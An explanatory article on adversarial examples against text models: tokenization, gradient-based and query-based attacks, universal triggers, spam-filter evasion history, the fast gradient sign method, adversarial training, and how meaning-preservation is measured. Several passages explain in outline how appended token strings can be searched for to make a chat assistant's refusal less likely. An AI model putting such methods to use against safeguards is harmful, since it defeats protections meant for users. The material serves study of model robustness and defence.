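# Token-level adversarial attacks on text models: how small input changes fool neural networks

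## What does a text model read, and what is an adversarial perturbation?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model err, even though the right answer is still the same. The change is called the perturbation. For a photograph, it is usually faint noise added to the pixels. Research in the field grew quickly after 2013, when researchers found that noise too weak to see could make deep image classifiers fail. For a text, the perturbation is made of swapped, inserted or appended tokens, the small units of text that a model reads. Researchers have built such attacks against classifiers that sort reviews by sentiment, against translation systems, and against the language models behind chat assistants.

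### From a film review to a probability

Before a classifier can label the review "film was great" as positive or negative, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each token's number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. According to Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), English tokens mostly coincide with words, but a German title of twelve words comes to 27 tokens. Byte-pair encoding, described in the University of Washington's *Tokenization* lecture, builds the vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Common words tend to end up as single tokens, while rare words and misspellings tend to end up in pieces. A typo that a reader hardly notices can therefore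 give the network quite a different sequence of tokens.

Suppose the vocabulary has only five tokens: film, was, great, superb, lamp. Each token has a one-hot vector, a list of five numbers with a 1 in the token's own place and zeros elsewhere. "Film" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and "great" is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Real vocabularies are much larger, with an estimated 60,000 to 300,000 tokens for a language model (Jurafsky and Martin, chapter *Neural Networks*). A one-hot vector only identifies its token, so "great" is no closer to "superb" than to "lamp".

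The next step replaces each one-hot vector with an embedding, a list of numbers by which the model represents the token. The embeddings sit in a table with one row per token, and multiplying the table by a one-hot vector picks out the matching row. Training sets the numbers, and tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar rows. A row in a real model might have 768 or 1,024 numbers. Two are enough here, with invented values:

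| Token | Embedding |
|---|---|
| film | (0.3, 0.6) |
| was | (0.0, 0.3) |
| great | (2.4, 0.0) |
| superb | (−0.6, 0.6) |
| lamp | (−1.5, 0.0) |

The simplest way to combine the three embeddings is to average them, which gives (0.9, 0.3) for "film was great". The classifier multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, say 1.0 and −0.2, and adds the results to get 0.9 − 0.06 = 0.84. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns this score z into a probability of 0.70 for "positive", which leaves 0.30 for "negative". Anything above 0.5 counts as positive, so the classifier labels the text correctly. Practical classifiers have many layers between the embeddings and the score, and take account of word order, which averaging ignores. But they also begin with a row lookup and end with a probability for each class.

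Replacing "great" with "superb" changes the average to (−0.1, 0.5), the score to −0.2, and the probability of "positive" to 0.45. The classifier now labels the review negative, though any reader would still call it favourable, so "Film was superb" is an adversarial example for this classifier. The error comes from poor values in the table's row for "superb", which a word might get if it were rare in the training texts.

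### Changing the input instead of the weights

Trying every word by hand would be slow, and attackers usually want a number they can use to track their progress. They use the loss, which measures how far a model's output is from a chosen target. For classifiers, it is normally the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* works through a film review with the same probabilities as the one above. If the review is positive, the loss is −ln 0.70 = 0.36. If it is negative, the model gave the correct label a probability of only 0.30, and the loss is 1.2. The loss is zero when the model gives the correct label a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

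The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number in a set. Training computes the gradient with respect to the model's weights and subtracts a small multiple of it from them, repeating this over many labelled texts to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the numbers that represent one input, and changes those numbers to raise the loss.

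In the small classifier, the input gradient for each token's embedding is (p − 1) × w / n, where p is the probability of "positive", w is the pair of weights and n is the number of tokens. Here it is (0.70 − 1) × (1.0, −0.2) / 3, or about (−0.10, 0.02). The first number is negative, so lowering the first number of an embedding raises the loss, at a rate of about 0.1 per unit. If the first number for "great" drops from 2.4 to 2.1, the gradient predicts that the loss will rise by 0.03. Running the classifier again gives the same increase, from 0.36 to 0.39.

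An attacker could continue this way with an image, because a pixel's value can change very slightly. But someone who types text can only choose among the rows in the table, and no row is (2.1, 0.0). Belinkov and Glass (2018) point out in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* that changing an embedding slightly may produce a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any word.

A token-level attack targets a finished model and doesn't change its weights, so the model stays intact for everyone else. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes this from poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data or the model's parameters during the model's development.

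### From predicting tokens to refusing requests

A language model is also a classifier, and its classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary. It assigns each token a probability of coming next, given the text so far. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33 after the words "So long and thanks for". To generate text, the program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the model then assigns "the" a probability of 0.77.

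The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its steps (*Tokenization*, Hewitt, 2025, gives the general formula). For "all the", it is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, 0.82 + 0.26 = 1.08, which is a loss like the one for the film review. An attacker can choose any reply, compute its loss given a prompt, and look for changes to the prompt that lower that loss.

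A model trained only to continue web text makes a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin quote an early model that was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and answered, in English, that the small dog crossed the road. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which trains the model further on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the training signal comes only from the tokens in the response.

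Developers teach refusals the same way, by including improper requests in the instruction data with a polite refusal as the response to predict. In a further stage, called preference alignment, the model trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, so that the chosen response becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable. In one such pair, a parent who wants to go to the cinema asks the model to impersonate them in a chat with their daughter, who is home alone. In the chosen response, the model declines and suggests a babysitter, while in the rejected one it agrees.

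So in a model trained this way, a refusal is a continuation that training has made probable for certain prompts. The same weights produce refusals and all other replies, and no fixed rule enforces a refusal unless developers add a separate filter. The probability of refusing depends on every token in the input, including the user's text and the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before that text without showing them to the user). A prompt doesn't change the weights, and its effect ends with the conversation, but within that conversation a few more tokens can in principle change how likely the model is to refuse.

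### What the attacker can see, and what counts as an error

How an attacker searches for such tokens depends first on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. NIST defines white-box attacks more narrowly, requiring that the attacker also know the training data, and calls everything between the two extremes "gray-box". Research on text usually uses a looser definition; Belinkov and Glass call an attack white-box if it uses the model's parameters. The distinction matches fairly well how companies release language models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute its gradients, whereas people can use a closed-weight model only through a website or a programming interface.

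Black-box access also varies in how much of the output the attacker sees. With the small review classifier, an attacker who sees probabilities can try one swap after another and watch 0.70 fall towards 0.5. An attacker who sees only the label gets "positive" each time, with no sign of progress until the label flips. Both kinds of attack exist, and NIST reports that recent methods typically get past a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. A real attacker probably wouldn't have white-box access, but researchers assume it to see how a system performs in the worst case.

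Attacks can also be untargeted, aiming for any error, or targeted, aiming for a particular one. If a topic classifier sorts news into sport, business, science and politics, an untargeted attack on a sports report succeeds with any of the other three labels, while a targeted attack might accept only "business". As Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) explain in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, an untargeted attacker raises the loss for the true label, and a targeted attacker lowers the loss for the desired one. The two goals are the same when there are only two labels. Most text attacks up to 2018 were untargeted, which Belinkov and Glass attribute to the difficulty of targeted attacks. Attacks on assistants normally have a specific aim, since a garbled reply is of little use.

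The last choice is whether to attack one input or many. An attacker can tailor a change to a single review, or search for a universal trigger, which is a token sequence that causes the same error when attached to many different texts. Finding a trigger is harder because it has to work across a sample of texts. Once it is found, though, people can paste it into new texts without having access to the model's weights or understanding the search.

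### Counting successes

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's chosen error. They typically compute this rate only on inputs that the model handled correctly before the attack. This follows from the definition of an adversarial example that Roth and colleagues use, which requires the model to process the original as expected and fail on the altered version.

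Leaving those inputs in can even reverse a comparison between two classifiers. Suppose both are tested on the same 100 reviews, and the attack skips the reviews that a classifier already gets wrong.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 80 | 60 |
| Right before, wrong after | 40 | 24 |
| Attack success rate | 40/80 = 50% | 24/60 = 40% |
| Wrong after the attack, out of all 100 | 60% | 64% |

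B held up better than A on the reviews it classified correctly before the attack. B looks easier to attack in the last row because that row counts all 64 of its errors, including 40 it made before the attack. By that measure, an attack that changed nothing would "succeed" on 40% of B's inputs. Someone choosing between the two models may still prefer A, which gets 40 reviews right under attack compared with B's 36, but that comparison measures accuracy rather than how well the attack works.

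An assistant's prompts often have no correct label, so evaluators naturally start with prompts that the model refuses when they are unmodified. They then have to decide which replies count as a successful attack. The success rate also depends on how many edits, queries and attempts the attacker may use, so rates measured under different limits are hard to compare.

### Edits that keep the meaning, and tokens that have none

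Text attacks fall into two broad kinds, which differ in why the right answer stays the same. Some edit the text while trying to preserve its meaning, for example by replacing "great" with "superb". These attacks are valid only if the edit does preserve the meaning, which can be hard to judge. Roth and colleagues discuss an attack on an English-to-German translation system that translated "Save me it's over 100°F" correctly. When the attackers changed 100 to 102, the German output gave the temperature as 22°C. The translation is plainly wrong, but the edit also changed the temperature in the input, so a strict rule about meaning would exclude this example while allowing "above" in place of "over". Roth and colleagues note that letting the attacker substitute any token makes the attack simpler and more effective, but the result is very likely to be ungrammatical and to lose its meaning.

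Other attacks keep the original text and add tokens that need not mean anything. "Film was great lamp lamp" is odd, but the correct label is still "positive" because the added tokens have no bearing on the writer's opinion of the film. In the small classifier, the two extra tokens pull the average down to (−0.06, 0.18), which lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.48 and flips the predicted label. Appending "just kidding" would not count as an adversarial perturbation, because a human reader would change their mind too.

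The two kinds suit different situations. A spammer has to keep the message readable to its recipients, and a researcher testing how a classifier handles ordinary variation in wording also needs readable text. An attacker typing a prompt into an assistant has no human reader to satisfy, so they can append a string of fragments that no person would write.

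## How did researchers find that tiny changes fool deep networks, and why does it happen?

Researchers were fooling spam filters about ten years before anyone reported the effect in deep networks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field from 2004. They complain that many papers start the history with deep image classifiers, and that this later work rediscovered what people studying spam and malware already knew. It is easy to see why the early filters failed because they were linear, meaning that each word added to or subtracted from a score.

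### Spam filters and good words

A naive Bayes filter, the usual kind at the time, weights each word by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in spam to its probability in legitimate mail. A word like "sale" tends to get a positive weight, and a word that occurs mostly in legitimate mail gets a negative one. The filter adds up the weights of a message's words and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold.

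In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game against a spammer who knows all of these weights. Every change to a message has some downside for the spammer, such as making the sales pitch less clear, so the spammer wants the set of changes with the smallest downside that brings the total under the threshold. If every added word has the same downside, the best plan is to add words in order, starting with the most negative weight, until the message gets through.

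They tested this on a linguistics mailing list with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, letting the spammer make up to 20 changes per message. The filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages, and all 481 once the spammer added words. When the spammer could only swap in synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, the filter still missed 408. A second filter, designed to counter this specific spammer, missed 93 messages with added words and 164 with synonyms. When the spammer and the filter took turns adapting, they never reached a stable state. After retraining, words that the spammer had used heavily lost their negative weights, so the spammer dropped them, and a round later they were useful again.

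A real spammer doesn't know the filter's weights, so Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, assumed that the spammer can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. They proved that if the inputs to a linear classifier can take any value, an attacker can find a change almost as small as the smallest one that fools it, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The problem is harder when the inputs are words, because a word is either in a message or not. Even working out whether a given word can ever affect the result is then NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Lowd and Meek still found an efficient attack that never needs more than twice the minimum number of changes.

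Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* describes a practical version, which they tried on filters trained on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages. The attacker changes an accepted message one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The attacker then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to this message, which is only just over the spam threshold. Any word that gets it accepted must have a negative weight.

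With more than 60,000 queries, the attack got half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter by adding 29 words. It needed nine words against a maximum-entropy filter, another linear model, which in normal use missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. The more accurate filter was easier to fool because some of its weights were much larger. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, since spammers were already padding their mail with them.

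Retraining the filters on attacked messages was the only remedy that worked, and it brought both back to about their original performance. How long that lasts depends on how quickly the filter's operators retrain compared with how quickly spammers find new words.

### Following the gradient

Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 study in which Šrndić and Laskov attacked a detector for malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the files past a nonlinear classifier, and they suspected that the classifier's complicated transformation of its inputs was too hard to invert. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers, and an attacker doesn't need to invert the transformation, because the gradient gives the direction in which the score changes fastest.

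Biggio, Corona and colleagues built an attack on this idea in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013). Suppose g(x) is a score that is high for malicious inputs, x₀ is the attacker's original file, and d measures how far a modified file x is from it. The attack tries to

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max.

The attack takes repeated small steps down the gradient, and whenever a step takes the input outside the permitted region, the attack moves it back to the edge. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, the target was a linear classifier trained on 100 images to distinguish 3s from 7s. The attack turned a 3 into an image that the classifier labelled 7, although it only weakly resembled a 7.

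For PDF files, the inputs were keyword counts, which the attacker could raise but not lower. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear classifier. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker could not inspect the target and instead attacked a substitute classifier trained on 100 files that the target had labelled.

Neural networks at first looked much more robust, largely because the attacker's search got stuck. Their score was almost flat around most malicious files, so the gradient gave the attacker no direction to follow. The attack could make progress again when Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the input towards known legitimate files.

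### The smallest change that alters a label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon without thinking about attackers. According to Biggio and Roli, the team wanted to know what deep networks had learned to look for in an image, so they searched for the smallest change that would alter the network's label. They expected the object or its background to change noticeably, but the altered images looked the same as the originals.

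To state the search exactly, let x be an image whose pixels run from 0 to 1, f(x) the label the network gives it, and l some wrong label. The task is to find a change r that will

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still between 0 and 1.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The condition on the label is awkward for a gradient method, because a label jumps from one value to another with nothing in between. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the loss for the wrong label, which changes smoothly, and solved

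minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l), with the same limits on the pixels.

The first term keeps the change small, the second pulls the output towards l, and c sets the balance between them. For each value of c they ran L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses the gradients from its recent steps to estimate how the loss curves. They then searched over c for a small change that still produced the wrong label. The loss of a deep network has many local minima, and L-BFGS may settle in one that isn't the lowest, so smaller changes than the ones they report may exist.

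This differs from the earlier attack, which fixed the size of the change and maximized the error. Biggio and Roli argue that fixing the size is the better test of security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop as soon as the label flips. Finding the smallest change is more useful for measuring how sensitive a network is.

Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. For AlexNet, an image classifier, the average over 64 examples was 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. AlexNet labelled a whole set of these altered photographs "ostrich". The researchers' search found a change that fooled the network for every image they tried, on every network they tested.

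Most of their measurements used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each. A distortion of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers to 0%. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times as large, made the digits hard to read. Yet 51% of them still got the right label, so the size of the change can't explain the errors.

### Errors that several networks share

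Szegedy and colleagues tested whether these tiny changes exploit quirks specific to each network by altering images to fool one model and giving them to the others. The table shows some of the error rates on the MNIST training images. The strong and weak penalties differ in how heavily training discouraged large weights, and an autoencoder is a network that first learns to reconstruct its input.

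| Images altered to fool | Linear, weak penalty | Linear, strong penalty | Network, 100 units per layer | Network, 200 units per layer | Autoencoder | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty | 100% | 22.7% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.062 |
| Linear, strong penalty | 71.9% | 100% | 48.1% | 47.0% | 34.4% | 0.14 |
| Network, 100 units | 28.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2.0% | 0.058 |
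| Network, 200 units | 38.2% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% | 0.086 |
| Nothing (random noise) | 5.0% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.1 |
| Nothing (original images) | 6.7% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |

Errors carry over from one model to another, but unevenly. Images altered to fool the 200-unit network also fooled the 100-unit network 20.3% of the time, while larger random changes never did. In several other pairs, the rate was only a few per cent. The strongly penalised linear model's error rates overstate how well attacks carried over, because it already got 21.2% of the original images wrong and most attacks built for other models barely raised that figure. The images that carried over best were also the most heavily distorted, so these results can't separate the effect of the source model from that of the distortion.

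Shared training data explains a good part of why the models made the same errors, but not all of it. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Test images altered to fool the first network raised the second one's error rate only from about 2% to 5.9%. When the researchers enlarged the same changes to a distortion of 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size produced an error rate of 2.7%. A network with a different design, trained on the same half as the first, got 98% of the enlarged examples wrong.

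### Pockets, stretching and high dimensions

Szegedy and colleagues suggested how a network can do well on new images even though almost every one has a misclassified image right next to it. They proposed that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, rather like the rational numbers among the reals. Virtually every image would have a pocket near it, but the pockets would be so improbable that an ordinary test set would almost never contain an image from one.

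They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a small change in its input. Multiplying the limits for the eight layers gives a factor of nearly 800,000 for the whole network. As they acknowledge, a large upper limit doesn't prove that harmful changes exist.

A presenter at a Carnegie Mellon University reading group in November 2014 found this unconvincing because a single stretching limit describes the whole function, while the puzzle is about what happens near particular images (slides in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, 2014).

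David Choi, a member of the audience, wondered whether the effect was normal in very high dimensions, where most of a body's volume lies close to its surface. The outermost 1% of a ball's radius holds about 3% of its volume in three dimensions, but more than 99.9% in 784 dimensions. If the set of images with a given label resembles such a body, most images in it will be close to a boundary.

### The linear explanation

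In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) also attributed the problem to high dimensions, but their reasoning was simpler. They argued that deep networks are fooled because they are too linear, contrary to earlier explanations based on excessive nonlinearity.

Take a linear score, in which each input number xᵢ is multiplied by a weight wᵢ and the results are added. If an attacker adds ηᵢ to each input, the score changes by the sum of all the products wᵢηᵢ. Suppose that no single change may be larger than ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, which in symbols is η = ε sign(w). Every input then raises the score by ε|wᵢ|. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the total is

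change in score = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn.

The limit on each pixel stays at ε regardless of the number of pixels, n, but the effect on the score grows with n. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has an n of 10,000. If m and ε are both 0.01, each pixel moves the score by 0.0001, and together they move it by 1.0. In the small film-review classifier, a drop of 1.0 would take the score from 0.84 to −0.16 and the probability of "positive" from 0.70 to 0.46.

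Suppose that the weights are all the same size and the attacker picks each sign by tossing a coin. The positive and negative contributions then mostly cancel. The average change in the score is zero, and a typical change is ε × m × √n, or 0.01, which is a hundredth of the change from aligned signs. To match that change, the random changes would have to be a hundred times larger, which for these pixels means the full range from black to white. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, the ratio is 28. This is at least consistent with the earlier finding that noise 16 times as large as the chosen changes did less damage.

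### One step along the signs

A deep network has no single list of weights connecting pixels to its output. But near any particular image, the gradient of the loss plays the same part. Goodfellow and colleagues put the gradient where the weights had been:

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the loss, θ is the network's weights, x is the image, y is its correct label, and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the image. They called this the fast gradient sign method. It computes one gradient and takes one step, whereas the L-BFGS search needs many steps for every image.

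The same calculation works on the embeddings of "film was great". The gradient there was about (−0.10, 0.02) for each token, so the signs are minus and plus. With ε = 0.3, the first number of every embedding falls by 0.3 and the second rises by 0.3. The score drops by 0.3 × (1.0 + 0.2) = 0.36, but changing the label would take an ε of 0.7. Each embedding has only two numbers, so there are few small effects to add up.

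Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to a photograph by using an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. For their MNIST tests they used ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. This change is visible, but they considered the test fair because MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits easily. The table gives the results for a softmax classifier, which is a linear model for several classes, and for a maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. Confidence is the average probability the model gave to its wrong answers.

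| Model | Error on attacked digits | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout, trained with random ±ε on each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout, trained with random noise between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Maxout, trained on attacked digits | 17.9% | 81.4% |

### Training on the attacks

The last row is an early result for adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs paired with their correct answers. Szegedy and colleagues had introduced the idea for deep networks the year before. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training data and continually replaced some of them with new ones. Their small network's error on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best alternative they mention. But running L-BFGS repeatedly during training was too slow for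 wide use.

The fast gradient sign method made adversarial training fast enough to be practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on the average of its loss on the original digits and its loss on attacked digits, generating the attacks from the current weights so that they kept up with the network as it changed. This also reduced the error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network later averaged 0.78%. The 17.9% error rate on attacked digits doesn't show how well the network would resist a stronger attack, because the test used the same one-step method as the training.

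The table shows that training on random noise barely helped, as the εmn argument predicts. Noise with random signs has an expected effect of zero on a linear score, so most noisy digits are no harder to classify than clean ones, and some are easier. Random noise almost never has the one combination of signs that causes the errors.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried averaging twelve maxout networks, but the error rate was still 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve together. Radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near a learned point, got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%. This low confidence fits the theory, because the units are strongly nonlinear. However, these networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions were hard to train. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the linearity that makes networks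 easy to train also makes them easy to fool.

### Are networks really that linear?

The argument is exact for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s, and the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, the argument assumes that the gradient at the original image is still reasonably accurate after the attack has changed all the pixels. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) wrote in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* that they knew of no rigorous test of that assumption.

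Sotoudeh and Thakur could test it exactly because many networks are built from linear pieces. A common unit, the ReLU, outputs a weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The network is a linear function until a unit switches between the two, which changes the slope. Their method finds every point where this happens on a straight line between two images, so they could count the linear pieces between an image and its fast-gradient-sign version.

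If the linear explanation were strictly true, there would be only one piece, but the researchers found many. The attack direction also tended to cross more pieces than a random direction did. In one set of tests on normally trained networks, the median ratio of pieces crossed in the attack direction to pieces crossed in a random one was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios fell between 0.99 and 1.76. So the attack direction was usually more nonlinear, though in about a quarter of the cases it wasn't.

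The linear approximation would still be a good one if all the pieces had nearly the same slope, however many there were. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line and found an average error of more than 250%. They concluded that the central assumption of the linear explanation is false.

That objection seems right if the claim is that a network behaves like one linear function all the way from an image to its adversarial version. In that case, a formula based on the starting gradient can't be trusted to predict how much the loss will rise. But the attack uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient, and it succeeds if the loss is high enough at the adversarial image. The slope can change a good deal along the way, as long as enough of the small changes still help raise the loss. This would explain why such a crude method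 fools networks that are far from linear.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's other finding is harder to reconcile with the idea that networks are too linear. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces along the same distance, so they were more linear than ordinary ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether this helps make the networks robust or is a side effect. The εmn formula suggests a possible explanation. The damage to a linear score depends on the total size of its weights, so a perfectly linear function with small weights is hard to move. On this reading, a network's vulnerability depends on how steeply its output changes along the attack direction. Goodfellow and colleagues' formula for training a logistic regression on attacked inputs is consistent with this, since it penalises the model by ε times the total size of its weights.

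The criticism therefore doesn't refute the arithmetic by which many small aligned changes add up, or the point that direction matters more than size. But it doesn't follow that linearity is the cause, and the arithmetic doesn't explain why training leaves a network so sensitive to patterns that people don't notice.

Researchers have also only partly explained why different models make the same errors. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights, so changing an input in one direction can fool them all. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both got an attacked digit wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a maxout network and a radial basis function network, the figure was 54.3%. A later explanation is that the shared errors come from patterns in the data that predict the label but that people don't use.

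The argument also requires that all parts of the input can change slightly at once, but tokens can't change slightly. For discrete inputs, Biggio and colleagues had already suggested in 2013 choosing the nearby real input whose change from the original best aligns with the gradient. In text, even the nearest alternative differs by a whole token, and a reader will usually notice it.

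## What counts as a small change to a text?

Attacks on images rely on small steps along a gradient and on a measure of how far the altered image is from the original. Belinkov and Glass point out that neither is easy to apply to text.

In the film-review classifier, even the smallest step away from "great" (2.4, 0.0) is large. The closest row is "film" (0.3, 0.6), and swapping it in lowers the first number by 2.1 and turns the sentence into "film was film". "Superb", the only sensible replacement, is even farther away.

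Distance is a problematic measure for text because two different texts are never indistinguishable, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. An attacker therefore has to decide which differences matter. A plagiarist trying to fool a checker needs correct grammar, but someone uploading an illegal PDF doesn't need to hide the alterations, because the readers don't mind them. Even a change that keeps the meaning can change the right answer, as when "why" becomes "wherefore" in a text that a classifier has to label as modern or early modern English.

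Some discrete inputs have an exact standard for what counts as a small change. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) counts an altered input x′ as adversarial if the model gives it the attacker's label and d(x, x′) ≤ γ, where the user chooses the distance d and the limit γ. For DNA, the paper sets d to zero if two sequences encode the same protein and to infinity otherwise. Changing 9–10% of the letters while keeping the protein the same cut a gene classifier's accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9%. English has no table of exact equivalents, so researchers use substitutes for distance, and each is sometimes wrong.

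### Counting edits and comparing words

The simplest substitute is the number of edits. Hamming distance counts replaced tokens, and Levenshtein distance also counts insertions and deletions. By either count, "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" is one word away from Shakespeare's line. Word overlap, a related measure, ignores order, so it can't distinguish "flights from New York to Florida" from "flights from Florida to New York". That example comes from Zhang, Baldridge and He's *PAWS* (2019), a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs that share most of their words.

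These mistakes happen because people can often reverse a statement by adding one word, but may need a whole new sentence to restate it faithfully. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) measures the word overlap in each pair as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words. The average was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for faithful restatements, so a threshold between those values would accept the typical reversal and reject the typical restatement.

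Embedding similarity compares individual words, usually by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way. For embeddings u and v of length 1, the cosine also determines the ordinary distance between them, since ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ. A minimum cosine of 0.9 is therefore equivalent to a maximum distance of about 0.45.

Words that occur in the same contexts get similar embeddings even if they are opposites, such as "east" and "west". *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) introduced a way to push synonyms together and antonyms apart, and many attacks use the corrected embeddings. But a word still has only one embedding for all its senses. TextFooler, a 2019 attack that uses these embeddings, turned a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Cosine similarity can also exclude good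 synonyms. In the five-word vocabulary, the cosine between "great" and "superb" is −0.71, while the cosine between "great" and "film" is 0.45.

### Comparing whole sentences

A sentence encoder turns a sentence into one list of numbers, and attackers compare two sentences by the cosine between their lists. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98. A threshold of 0.97 would therefore reject the minor rewording and accept the negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that the usual definition of sentence similarity rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation, which may be one reason for these scores. The problem is worse in longer texts, because each word has less effect on the encoding.

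These mistakes can make a correct model appear to have failed. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, gives an example from entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence says that two bearded men sit side by side. An attack changed the second from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the model changed its answer from "follows" to "contradicts". The new answer is correct, but the encoder gave the two versions a similarity score of 0.93, so an attacker using a threshold of 0.9 would have counted the attack as a success.

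Morris tested two such checkers by swapping three words for their antonyms and measuring how often the similarity stayed above the threshold. In all nine combinations of dataset and target model, the Universal Sentence Encoder separated good changes from bad ones better than BERTScore, which compares texts token by token. Researchers still use BERTScore for this purpose. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on automated peer review, reports scores above 0.98 as evidence that word swaps kept the meaning. These scores are weak evidence because about nine in ten words were unchanged.

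More recent work often uses a language model as the judge instead. In the *SECA* (2025) attack, the model answers yes or no to whether two prompts are equivalent. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for rewording prompts, combines a language-model judge with edit distance. Each measure helps to interpret the other, because a verdict of "same meaning" is not very informative if the wording barely changed, and a large edit distance doesn't show whether the meaning was preserved. But the judge is still a model and can make the kind of mistake that Morris found in encoders.

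### Grammar checks and human judges

Grammar checkers such as LanguageTool, which applies thousands of hand-written rules, catch swaps like "a grates, lanky flick". They accept "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day", even though the swap changes Shakespeare's meaning. They would also reject "Shall I compares thee", which anyone can understand, and Roth and colleagues note that grammar checks make no sense for attacks that imitate non-native English. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), a checker found more errors than in the original text in 34.7% of the versions written by people, compared with 56.5% of TextFooler's.

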